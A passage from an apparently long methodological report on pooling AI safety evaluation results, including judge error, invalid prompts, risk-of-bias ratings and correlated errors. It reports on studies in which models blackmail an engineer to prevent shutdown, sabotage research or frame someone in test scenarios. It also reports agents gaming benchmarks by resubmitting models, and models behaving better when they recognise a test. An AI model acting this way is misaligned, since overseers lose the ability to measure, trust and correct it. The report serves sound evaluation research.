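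The audit also found that false alarms accumulate when a test allows many attempts. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time, then by the attempt formula the judge will have flagged at least one answer to 63% of requests after 100 attempts. The lab would report the same success rate as for the undefended model in the table above.

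Agreement between two judges can be reassuring, but it is not conclusive. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of safety in Bengali, used two judges from different companies to assess 15,822 responses. The judges put the overall attack success rate at 53.6% and 50.0%, and they ranked the models in almost the same order. Other pairs of judges disagree much more. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge found 24% success against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT found 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. Judges can also make the same mistakes. On some requests in the *Coin Flip* audit, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

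Judge error also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A benchmark with many finance questions would therefore probably contain more judge error than one about violence, even with the same judge.

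These errors reflect a disagreement about what the judge should look for. In the *Coin Flip* audit, human raters counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Other researchers treat useless instructions as a failed attack. A judge that applied one definition perfectly would make many errors under the other, and reviewers cannot use a statistical correction to choose between the definitions.

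### Prompts that are not really harmful

A test whose prompts do not represent harmful requests is flawed even if its judge is good. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier team had written to break the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any attack, the models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with more than 80% in some categories. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might do so in seven, and clearly would not in two. Several prompts asked only whether the model was able to do something forbidden.

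Harmless prompts in a benchmark can make a technique look too weak or too strong. Suppose a quarter of the prompts are harmless, and the judge counts every answer to them as harmful compliance. On the other three quarters, the technique cuts harmful compliance from 20% to 10%. If the model answers all the harmless prompts both with and without the technique, the overall rate falls from 40% to 32.5%, a reduction of 19% instead of 50%. If the technique makes the model refuse all the harmless prompts, the overall rate falls to 7.5%, a reduction of 81%. The lab would then be reporting a side effect, the refusal of legitimate questions, as a gain in safety.

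### Evidence from reviews of benchmarks

These problems concern construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 experts assessing them. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the thing measured had several possible definitions or no clear one. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example and say that benchmarks of alignment, or how well models behave as intended, often have this problem.

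Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Missing uncertainty estimates are the easier problem for a meta-analysis, because reviewers can often calculate a standard error themselves if a report gives the number of prompts the lab ran and the number of answers the judge flagged. But they can't work out from those counts what a score was meant to measure if the report doesn't define it.

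Only 8.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed were about alignment, so their percentages mostly describe tests of abilities such as reasoning and coding. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found similar weaknesses. Of these benchmarks, 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests passed or failed, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a benchmark score does not necessarily halve the harm that people experience. Even a valid pooled estimate would therefore describe behaviour on tests, and a review would need further evidence to support a claim about harm in everyday use.

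AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues studied, is one of the more careful benchmarks, but reviewers could still record its results in different ways. Researchers built it from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its judge gives each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance, and the headline figure is the share of answers that score 1. If a model refuses 80% of requests, answers 15% ambiguously and complies with 5%, one review team could record a failure rate of 20% and another a harmful compliance rate of 5%. The AIR 2024 paper reports how well the judge agrees with humans, but it gives refusal rates without confidence intervals and does not fully record the judge's settings.

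### What a reviewer can do

Reviewers have five main methods for dealing with reports that measure different things. Two of them would put the results on a common scale, but published reports usually provide too little information to use either method.

| Option | What reviewers need | Do published reports usually permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to the same number of attempts | The outcome of every attempt at each request | Rarely |
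| Correct for judge error | The judge's TPR and FPR on answers from each version of the model | Rarely |
| Stratify, or analyse similar tests in separate groups | A clear account of the attempts, judge and prompts | Often only roughly |
| Request item-level outputs | Records of each prompt, answer and score, and a lab willing to share them | Not from the report itself, so reviewers have to ask |
| Exclude | A rule that the protocol fixed in advance | Yes, though unclear reporting can make the rule hard to apply |

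Conversion usually fails because the formula needs the chance of success for each request, but a report normally gives only the overall rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often left even the definition of that rate ambiguous and omitted the calculation from their published code. They say that researchers often cannot correct such problems afterwards without very detailed records. They ran new experiments because the existing records were not enough.

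Correcting for judge error is simple arithmetic if the error rates are available. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from the study of imperfect medical tests:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a reported rate of 26%, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the correction gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 20%, which is the true rate. The correction also widens the margin of error, because the lab estimates the TPR and FPR from a limited number of human labels. With 220 test answers, the uncorrected 26% has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. If humans had labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to measure the judge's errors, the method that Lee and colleagues use would give the corrected 20% a standard error of 4.8 points.

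Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying a judge's error rates from one study to others that used the same judge can make the results worse. Fiedler compared two models on knowledge questions, where the right answers are known. On biology questions, the judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates, especially when the judge is poor. In the earlier example of a technique that only changed the style of refusals, the shared correction would turn a false increase of 4 points into one of 5.

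Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's performance separately on each model. Few safety reports would allow this, since jailbreaking studies rarely make these measurements and report them even less often, according to Chouldechova and colleagues.

Stratification needs less information. Reviewers can average the results of one-attempt and hundred-attempt tests separately, or group tests by judge. But the groups soon become small. If three attempt limits and two judges divided the twelve illustrative reports into six groups of two, each group's average would have a standard error of 0.14. A group with an average of −0.25 would then have a 95% interval from −0.53 to 0.03, which includes zero. Sorting the reports may also be difficult, because labs do not describe their tests in a standard way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance open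 for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

It would help most if reviewers asked labs for item-level outputs, meaning every prompt, answer and score. Reviewers could then apply one judge to all the answers, check a sample of its scores against human labels, and remove prompts that are not harmful. If a lab had tried each prompt 100 times, reviewers could also count only the first attempt to match labs that tried each prompt once, but they could not get a 100-attempt result from a one-attempt test without running it again.

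*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run already produces item-level data, but that evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the totals. The paper's archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models shows that large-scale sharing is practical. Safety labs have an extra reason to withhold this data, since it may include dangerous instructions that worked. They could still share it privately with reviewers, or run the reviewers' judge themselves and release only the scores.

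When a lab will not share its records and its report does not explain its measure, reviewers can leave the report out of the average and list it separately. This can bias the average, because labs that document their tests well may also test more strictly and find smaller effects. The remaining reports would then not represent the whole field. Reviewers should therefore show which results they excluded and why, and ask the labs for the missing details again each time they update the living review.

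## How can a reviewer judge whether a safety study is biased?

Two reports can measure the same thing and still be misleading. A lab may have compared a carefully tuned technique with a poorly tuned baseline, or trained its model on cases very similar to those in the test. Reviewers have to look for such flaws even when the reports agree, because all of them may be flawed. Cochrane warned of this in an earlier edition of its handbook.

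### How reviewers rate a medical trial

Cochrane recommends a tool called RoB 2 for randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive the treatment. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, tell reviewers to rate individual results instead of a whole paper, because the same trial might count deaths reliably but measure pain badly.

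RoB 2 has five domains, each covering one way that bias can enter a result:

- the randomisation process
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result

Within each domain, reviewers answer a few mostly factual signalling questions. One is whether the people who measured the outcome knew which treatment each patient had received. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed rating for the domain: low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk.

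Suppose a doctor who knows which patients took a drug reads their X-rays. Reading an X-ray takes judgement, so reviewers rate the risk of bias in measurement as at least "some concerns". They rate it "high" if they think this knowledge probably influenced the readings. If the outcome were death, the doctor's knowledge would usually make no difference.

A study's overall rating is its worst rating in any domain, but reviewers can also rate it high risk if it has "some concerns" in several domains. They can override the algorithm if they write down why. Higgins and colleagues want reviewers to count only problems serious enough to affect the conclusions.

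A reviewer has reason for concern when a report omits something it should have stated, such as how many patients dropped out. But if the reviewer is looking for signs of a problem and the report mentions none, that doesn't count against the study, because there is no evidence of a problem. This distinction would matter a great deal in AI safety, where a company may describe a test in a single paragraph.

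Many medical studies do not assign treatments at random, and reviewers rate these with a related tool, ROBINS-I. They imagine the ideal randomised trial that would answer the question and judge how far the study falls short of it. Four of the seven domains in ROBINS-I resemble the last four in RoB 2. The other three cover confounding, the selection of participants, and errors in recording who received which treatment. Confounding occurs when something else affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do, for example when doctors give a new drug mainly to healthier patients. Reviewers rate the risk of bias as low, moderate, serious or critical, and a study rated "low" is about as trustworthy as a well-run randomised trial.

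### Which checks carry over to AI safety

Safety researchers can give exactly the same prompts to a model with and without the technique, whereas medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug under identical conditions. This large advantage removes some of the problems of medical studies, but not all.

| Domain in RoB 2 | Does it apply to a safety test? |
|---|---|
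| Randomisation | Mostly not, because both versions can answer every prompt. Unequal tuning is a greater danger. |
| Departures from the intended treatment | Partly. Models do not stop taking their medicine, but a lab may change another safeguard at the same time. |
| Missing outcome data | Yes. A judge may refuse to grade an answer, or a filter may remove it. |
| Measurement of the outcome | Yes. Researchers can hide from the judge which version wrote an answer, but the model may notice that it is in a test. |
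| Selection of the reported result | Yes, and the danger is greater because extra runs are cheap. |

ROBINS-I is the better guide when a company compares a new model with an older one, because a release usually includes several changes at once.

Neither medical tool has a domain for overlap between training and test data, because having seen a blood test before doesn't change a patient's result. Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers not to add domains to RoB 2, so a version for AI safety would have to be a separate tool, and someone would need to test how reliably people can use it. It could start with six domains.

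| Domain | Signalling questions |
|---|---|
| Fair baseline | Do the two versions differ only in the technique? Did the researchers tune the baseline or rival method as carefully? |
| Separate training and test data | Did the training data include test prompts or close variants? Did the researchers also test a different kind of case? |
| Technique as described | Does the code or model they tested match the description? Did any other safeguard change? |
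| Missing or filtered outputs | Did they score every answer from both versions? Could the harmful answers have been likelier to go unscored? |
| Judge validity and test awareness | Did they check the judge against human labels on both versions? Did the technique make the model better at recognising tests? |
| Selection of the reported result | How many variants did they try? Did they pick the one they report by its score on the same test? |

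Reviewers would also need an algorithm for rating the risk of bias in each domain. For training and test data, a study would get "high" if the lab trained on test prompts or close variants. A study that avoided this would get "some concerns" if the lab did not explain how it checked for overlap, and "low" if the lab checked and the test cases came from a different source than the training data.

The domain for missing outputs can be taken from medicine almost unchanged. Higgins and colleagues describe a trial in which 18 of 900 patients died, or 2%, but another 100 had no recorded outcome. If 20 of those 100 had died, the true death rate would be 3.8%. Unscored answers can distort a safety test in the same way. The judge described earlier refused to grade some answers, and most of those were successful attacks. Higgins and colleagues say there is no sensible threshold below which missing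 data are always harmless.

### When the model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This resembles the problem of patients who know which treatment they are taking, but hiding the treatment does not solve it, because the test itself gives the model clues. The scenario may be too neat, or a description of it may have appeared in the training data.

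If a model is equally aware of being tested with and without the technique, the test may understate harm in both cases. The comparison is at greater risk of bias when the technique changes that awareness. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests when it thinks they are real and 5% when it recognises a test. It recognises 20% of the test prompts before training and 60% afterwards. Its measured rate of harmful compliance falls from 17% to 11%, even though it would treat real users exactly as before. The log odds ratio is −0.51, twice the average effect in the illustrative review.

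A safety study can be biased if the model recognises that it is being tested, and reviewers can rarely detect this from the scores. They need to know whether the researchers measured how often each version of the model recognised the test, and whether they also used less artificial cases.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety technique that looked good on one test and poor on others. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude models behave in "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

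The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the honeypots. The average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with added instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The best version cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of examples cut it to about 1%.

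But training on cases similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A meta-analysis of honeypot scores would not show this. The technique would look exceptionally effective, because the fall from 22% to 3% is a log odds ratio of −2.21, almost nine times the average in the illustrative review.

Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked more broadly. In the honeypots, the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. Training on the advice examples still reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots about as much as training on the larger set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

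Kutasov and colleagues ran useful controls. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%, so extra training alone cannot explain the improvement. They also repeated some measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 examples and got similar results.

The researchers call trying many variants of the datasets one of the most important parts of the work, and they used the honeypot scores to help see which variants worked. A fall from 22% to about 1% is probably too large to come only from a lucky choice of variant, but its exact size is less certain. Reviewers would also have to ask for the underlying counts, because the introduction gives the final rate as zero, while the later claim of a 19-fold reduction from 19% implies 1%. A log odds ratio can't be calculated from a rate of zero without an adjustment.

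Both models finished their initial training before Anthropic published the honeypot study, so that training could not have included it. The models could still have recognised the situations as artificial. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the prompts as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might. Training could change how a model reads such a story without changing how it handles real work.

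Kutasov and colleagues also compare released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypot-like situations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is consistent with the experiments but is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways. Under ROBINS-I, confounding would be the main concern.

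### Choosing the best of 150 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took stronger precautions but also had a much larger search to guard against. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

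The main score measured how far the training moved the original model towards a perfect result, as a percentage of the gap between them. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for models that tell users what they want to hear, and the highest was for models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored.

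Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are too favourable, because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 is among the methods the paper reports as its best.

The design also includes tests that are harder to exploit. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the operating system blocked their access to an additional, held-out benchmark. On all ten problems, the method with the highest main score also beat the original model on this held-out benchmark. But Chen and colleagues used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for the final tests, so they treat Petri, an automated audit that played no part in the choice, as the real test. The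 chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every problem and length of conversation.

Petri has a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both generated the situations and judged the answers, and another Claude model had devised the training methods. If the models share a mistaken standard of good behaviour, the agents could produce behaviour that meets it and the judge could reward that behaviour. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness, but they do not describe checking for such increases in the small models in the main experiment.

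One study included a check that each method matched its description. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected any important mismatch. Few human research teams undergo such a check.

The table below applies the six domains to two results from each study. Other reviewers could reasonably disagree with some of the ratings.

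| Domain | Kutasov: test-like training, honeypots | Kutasov: advice training, separate audit | Chen: best method, benchmarks used in search | Chen: chosen method, Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair baseline | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Separate training and test data | High | Low | Some concerns | Low |
| Technique as described | Some concerns | Some concerns | Low | Low |
| Missing or filtered outputs | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns |
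| Judge validity and test awareness | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Selection of the reported result | High | Some concerns | High | Low |
| Overall | High | Some concerns | High | Some concerns |

Missing outputs are rated "some concerns" because neither main text accounts for any unscored answers. The advice result has "some concerns" in four domains, so a stricter reviewer could rate its overall risk of bias as high.

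A single rating for each paper would hide the most useful difference, between scores on tests that guided the work and scores on separate audits. Reviewers should pool the audit results if they can. The example protocol would not guarantee this, because its first choice is the test that the lab named as its main one. Preferring tests that played no part in developing the technique would be better.

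The rating can also change with the claim. The baseline was fair for testing whether training improved the small models, but not for claiming that AI agents outperformed people. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

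Their evidence on side effects needs similar care. They rejected a method only if its 95% interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the original model's. Because the instruction-following test had only 200 questions, this rule would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If falls and rises were equally likely and the results independent, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The results were not fully independent, since every method was tested on the same questions and some shared a base model, but the pattern still suggests a real decline. The abstract of the earlier version described general ability as preserved, and the later one as "largely" preserved. A living review should therefore record which version it rated and check the rating when a paper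 changes.

### The developer's interest in the result

Both studies come wholly or partly from Anthropic, which benefits if they succeed. Kutasov and colleagues tested the company's own models. Chen and colleagues trained other organisations' models, so Anthropic's main interest in that study was to show that Claude can do useful research.

RoB 2 has no separate domain for such interests. Higgins and colleagues mention them as a motive for selective reporting, along with the wish to publish something noteworthy. A safety review should record who paid for a study, who ran it and who could stop its publication, but keep this information separate from the six ratings. Otherwise reviewers might mark down a well-run study just because a company ran it, or penalise the same problem twice.

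The record would still be useful because the example protocol compares developers' tests with outsiders' tests. A large gap between their results would be a warning even if each study looked sound. Defences have often looked much weaker when outside researchers re-evaluated them. But outsiders have interests too, since a successful attack on a well-known defence is easier to publish than a failed one.

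A company's interests can also affect how it presents a finished study's results. In its public summary of Chen and colleagues' work, Anthropic reported that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The corresponding chart in the paper compares the average of the agents' best methods with the average of all the human ideas, but the best human ideas for deception closed more than half of the gap. Reviewers should therefore extract results from the full paper, not from an announcement.

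### Do the ratings change the answer?

For example, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of how AI assistants affect programmers' productivity and rated the studies' risk of bias with RoB 2 and ROBINS-I. The average effect was g = 0.33, meaning that productivity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. The average was 0.08 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.45) in the studies with lower risk of bias and 0.50 (0.19 to 0.80) in those with higher risk.

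The better studies alone do not show a clear benefit, but the difference between the two groups of studies was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). If the groups are independent, the published intervals imply a difference of 0.42, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.90, which is compatible with either no difference or a very large one.

Even a significant difference would not have proved that bias caused it. The average effect also varied significantly by setting, from 0.73 in laboratories to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. If the studies at higher risk of bias were more often laboratory experiments, the setting could explain part of the gap. Safety reviewers would face the same problem if, for example, the weaker studies also tended to use older models.

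The results of the illustrative review could be similarly unclear. Suppose six of its twelve reports have a lower risk of bias and average −0.15, while the other six average −0.35. The overall average is still −0.25. The 95% interval for the lower-risk group runs from −0.31 to 0.01, which just includes zero. The difference between the groups is 0.20, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.43. Reviewers should show both averages and put more trust in the lower-risk group's, but they could not say that bias had caused the difference.

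### Why ratings should not become a score

Trained reviewers often disagree about risk of bias. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two experts independently answered the RoB 2 questions for 20 trials of treatments for children. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.40. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.40 means they agree 70% of the time.

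The final ratings may also fail to separate studies clearly. Across 521 trials, 58% were rated "some concerns" overall, 30% high risk and 12% low risk. If safety studies followed the same pattern, most would be rated "some concerns", and readers would need the answers behind each rating to tell them apart.

Rating is also slow. RoB 2 has 22 signalling questions and takes a trained reviewer at least half an hour per trial, so a living review has good reason to automate it. Chintalapati and colleagues compared four language models with human raters on 245 trials. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models were generally too cautious and often answered "no information" when the report contained the evidence. Newer models may well do better, but they can't answer some questions about selective reporting unless someone supplies the protocol or another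 document outside the paper.

Automating the ratings would create an extra conflict of interest in AI safety if a company's model rated the company's own research. Reviewers could use models from at least two developers to find relevant passages, and have two people make the final judgements. They should publish the reasons for each rating, so that readers who disagree can change the rating and recalculate the average.

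Cochrane has long "emphatically discouraged" turning the answers into a single quality score. Adding up points lets good work in some domains offset a fatal flaw in another. Suppose each of the six domains earns two points for low risk, one for some concerns and none for high risk. A study that trained its model on the test questions but did everything else well would score 10 out of 12. A study with "some concerns" in three domains would score 9, although its result could be far more trustworthy.

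Weighting reports by their scores would not remove the bias either. If the six reports at higher risk of bias in the illustrative review counted half as much as the others, the average would move only from −0.25 to −0.22, still far from the others' average of −0.15.

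## What goes wrong when studies share benchmarks, models and judges?

A risk-of-bias rating covers one report at a time, so it can't show that the same chance error has skewed two sound reports. Suppose two labs test refusal training on the same 220 prompts, and the set happens to contain many requests the training handles well. Both labs will overstate the effect, and their results will seem to confirm each other.

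### How reports come to share errors

| What the reports share | How it can push their results in the same direction |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The set contains unusually many requests that the technique handles well, or badly |
| Base model | The technique suits one model's weaknesses better than other models' |
| Judge | The judge makes the same mistakes in every test |
| Baseline run | An unluckily high rate of harmful answers makes every technique compared with it look better |
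| Authors | A team reuses its code, tuning habits and definition of harm |

Larry Hedges's *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (2010) treats each result as the true effect in that study plus an estimation error. It allows the errors, the true effects, or both to be correlated across studies. Labs that use the same prompts share part of their estimation error. Labs that start from the same base model probably also have similar true effects, so ten reports on one model family provide a lot of information about that family and little about any other.

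Dependence between studies can do harm in two ways. Correlated chance errors make the pooled result look more precise than it is, but reviewers who know the correlation can correct for this by widening the interval. A shared bias shifts the average, and adding more reports with the same bias does not reduce it. If the true log odds ratio is −0.15 and every report is 0.10 too favourable, 1,200 otherwise independent reports would give a 95% interval from −0.26 to −0.24, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

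### The effective number of reports

Suppose k reports each have standard error s, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k²:

Var(M) = [k × s² + k(k − 1) × r × s²] / k² = (s²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is zero, this is the ordinary formula, s²/k. Otherwise the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing k by that factor gives the effective number of reports, which is how many independent reports would give the same precision:

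effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the illustrative review, k is 12 and s is 0.20. With r = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.5, or 6.5. The standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.147, and the interval, originally −0.36 to −0.14, becomes −0.54 to 0.04. The twelve reports provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones.

| Correlation r | Standard error | 95% interval | Effective number of reports | Limit as more reports are added |
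|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | −0.36 to −0.14 | 12 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | −0.41 to −0.09 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.103 | −0.45 to −0.05 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.147 | −0.54 to 0.04 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.181 | −0.60 to 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The interval includes zero once r exceeds about 0.35. More reports of the same kind would not help much, because as k grows, the effective number of independent reports approaches 1/r. At r = 0.5 the limit is 2, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.141. Even a thousand such reports averaging −0.25 would give an interval that includes zero.

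Some pairs of real reports are more correlated than others. If the reports have equal standard errors and equal weights, reviewers can use the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose each of the four labs supplied three of the twelve reports, with a correlation of 0.5 within labs and none between them. Only 12 of the 66 pairs come from the same lab, so the average correlation is 0.09, the standard error is 0.082, and the effective number of reports is 6. A small correlation between labs can therefore matter more than a large one within them, because many more pairs come from different labs.

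### How large the correlation might be

When reports share a baseline run, reviewers can calculate the correlation between their results. In the 220-prompt test described earlier, the plain model gave 88 harmful answers and the model with the technique gave 75. The variance of the log odds ratio is 0.039, of which the plain model contributes 1/88 + 1/132, or 0.019. If a second report compares another version of the technique with the same run, the two results share that 0.019, and their correlation is 0.019/0.039, or about 0.48. An r of 0.5 is therefore realistic for a paper that tests several techniques against one undefended model.

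The correlation that comes from judges is harder to know. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges gave about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

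Judges from different companies may still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Five smaller open-weight models had less correlated errors (0.29) but were also less accurate (65% against 71%). A mixed panel of eleven judges, six of them frontier models, was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges.

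Hossain and colleagues also show how often dependence changes a conclusion. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges preferred one side. For one type of question, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a statistically significant preference in 79% of the sets, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in only 52%. The difference was smaller for some other types and almost disappeared for mathematics.

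These figures describe judges' errors on single items, so they are not estimates of r for a meta-analysis. There, r describes the errors in whole effect sizes, which also depend on the prompts, the models and how the judge's mistakes differ with and without the technique. But the figures show that two labs cannot assume their judges are independent just because the judges come from different companies.

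The models that labs test are also alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the trend extends to safety failures, reports on the best models from different labs may become less independent over time.

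### Why the usual warning sign can fail

Reviewers normally look for trouble by checking whether the results scatter more than chance would produce. A common statistic is Q, the weighted sum of squared distances from the average:

Q = Σ Wᵢ(Yᵢ − M)²

If twelve independent reports differ only by chance, Q should be about 11, one less than the number of reports. A much larger value suggests real heterogeneity. The statistic I² is the share of Q above that expected value, or zero if Q is below it.

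A bias that every report shares has no effect on Q. If a faulty judge lowers all twelve results by 0.10, their average also falls by 0.10, so each result's distance from the average stays the same. I² could be zero even though every result is wrong.

Correlated chance errors move the reports' results together, so the results scatter less around their average and Q is smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. With r = 0.5 and no real heterogeneity, the expected value of Q falls from 11 to 5.5. This can hide real differences between the reports. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.14, most of them would lie between −0.53 and 0.03, but Q would average 11, as it would with independent errors and no heterogeneity. Reviewers would then probably estimate little or no heterogeneity, and a random-effects model would add too little uncertainty because it estimates τ² from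 the same scatter. Close agreement between reports that share a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the technique works equally well everywhere.

### Keeping one result from each group

The simplest remedy is to group reports that share something important, reduce each group to one result, and pool those results. Reviewers can choose one report from each group by a rule fixed in advance, or average the group's reports. In the illustrative review, choosing one report from each of four labs would give a standard error of 0.10 and an interval from −0.45 to −0.05, if the labs were independent.

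This fails when the groups overlap. Labs A and B may share a benchmark, B and C a base model, and C and D a judge, so any way of dividing the labs puts some dependent reports in different groups. If the correlation between every pair of labs were 0.5, the true standard error of the four-report average would be 0.158, but the reviewers would report 0.10. Grouping by benchmark instead might leave only one group, and so only one result. The method also discards information about why results differ within a group.

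### Dividing a shared baseline

When several comparisons use one baseline run, reviewers can split the run between them. For two techniques, each comparison would get 110 of the 220 baseline answers, including 44 harmful ones. This makes each result less precise. The pooled standard error after the split is 0.17, which is correct for the average of the two original results. Treating those results as independent gives 0.14, which is too low.

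Splitting the baseline overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the two techniques. Both were tested against the same baseline, so chance variation in the baseline cancels when reviewers compare them, and the difference has a standard error of 0.20. After the split, the calculation treats the baselines as separate and gives 0.34, which could make a real difference look like chance. Splitting also works poorly when harmful answers are rare, because a baseline with two harmful answers cannot be divided sensibly among three techniques.

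*Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024) describes two other options for medical trials with several treatment groups. Reviewers can combine the eligible groups into one comparison, which would suit three slightly different versions of refusal training but not refusal training and an output filter. They can also use network meta-analysis, which estimates the effects of several treatments together and accounts for groups that appear in more than one comparison. Neither option addresses the case where two labs ran separate baselines on the same prompts.

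### Modelling the dependence

A multilevel model keeps all the reports and divides their variation into parts. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021), in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, recommend one version as a first choice for many reviews. Without any explanatory variables, it is:

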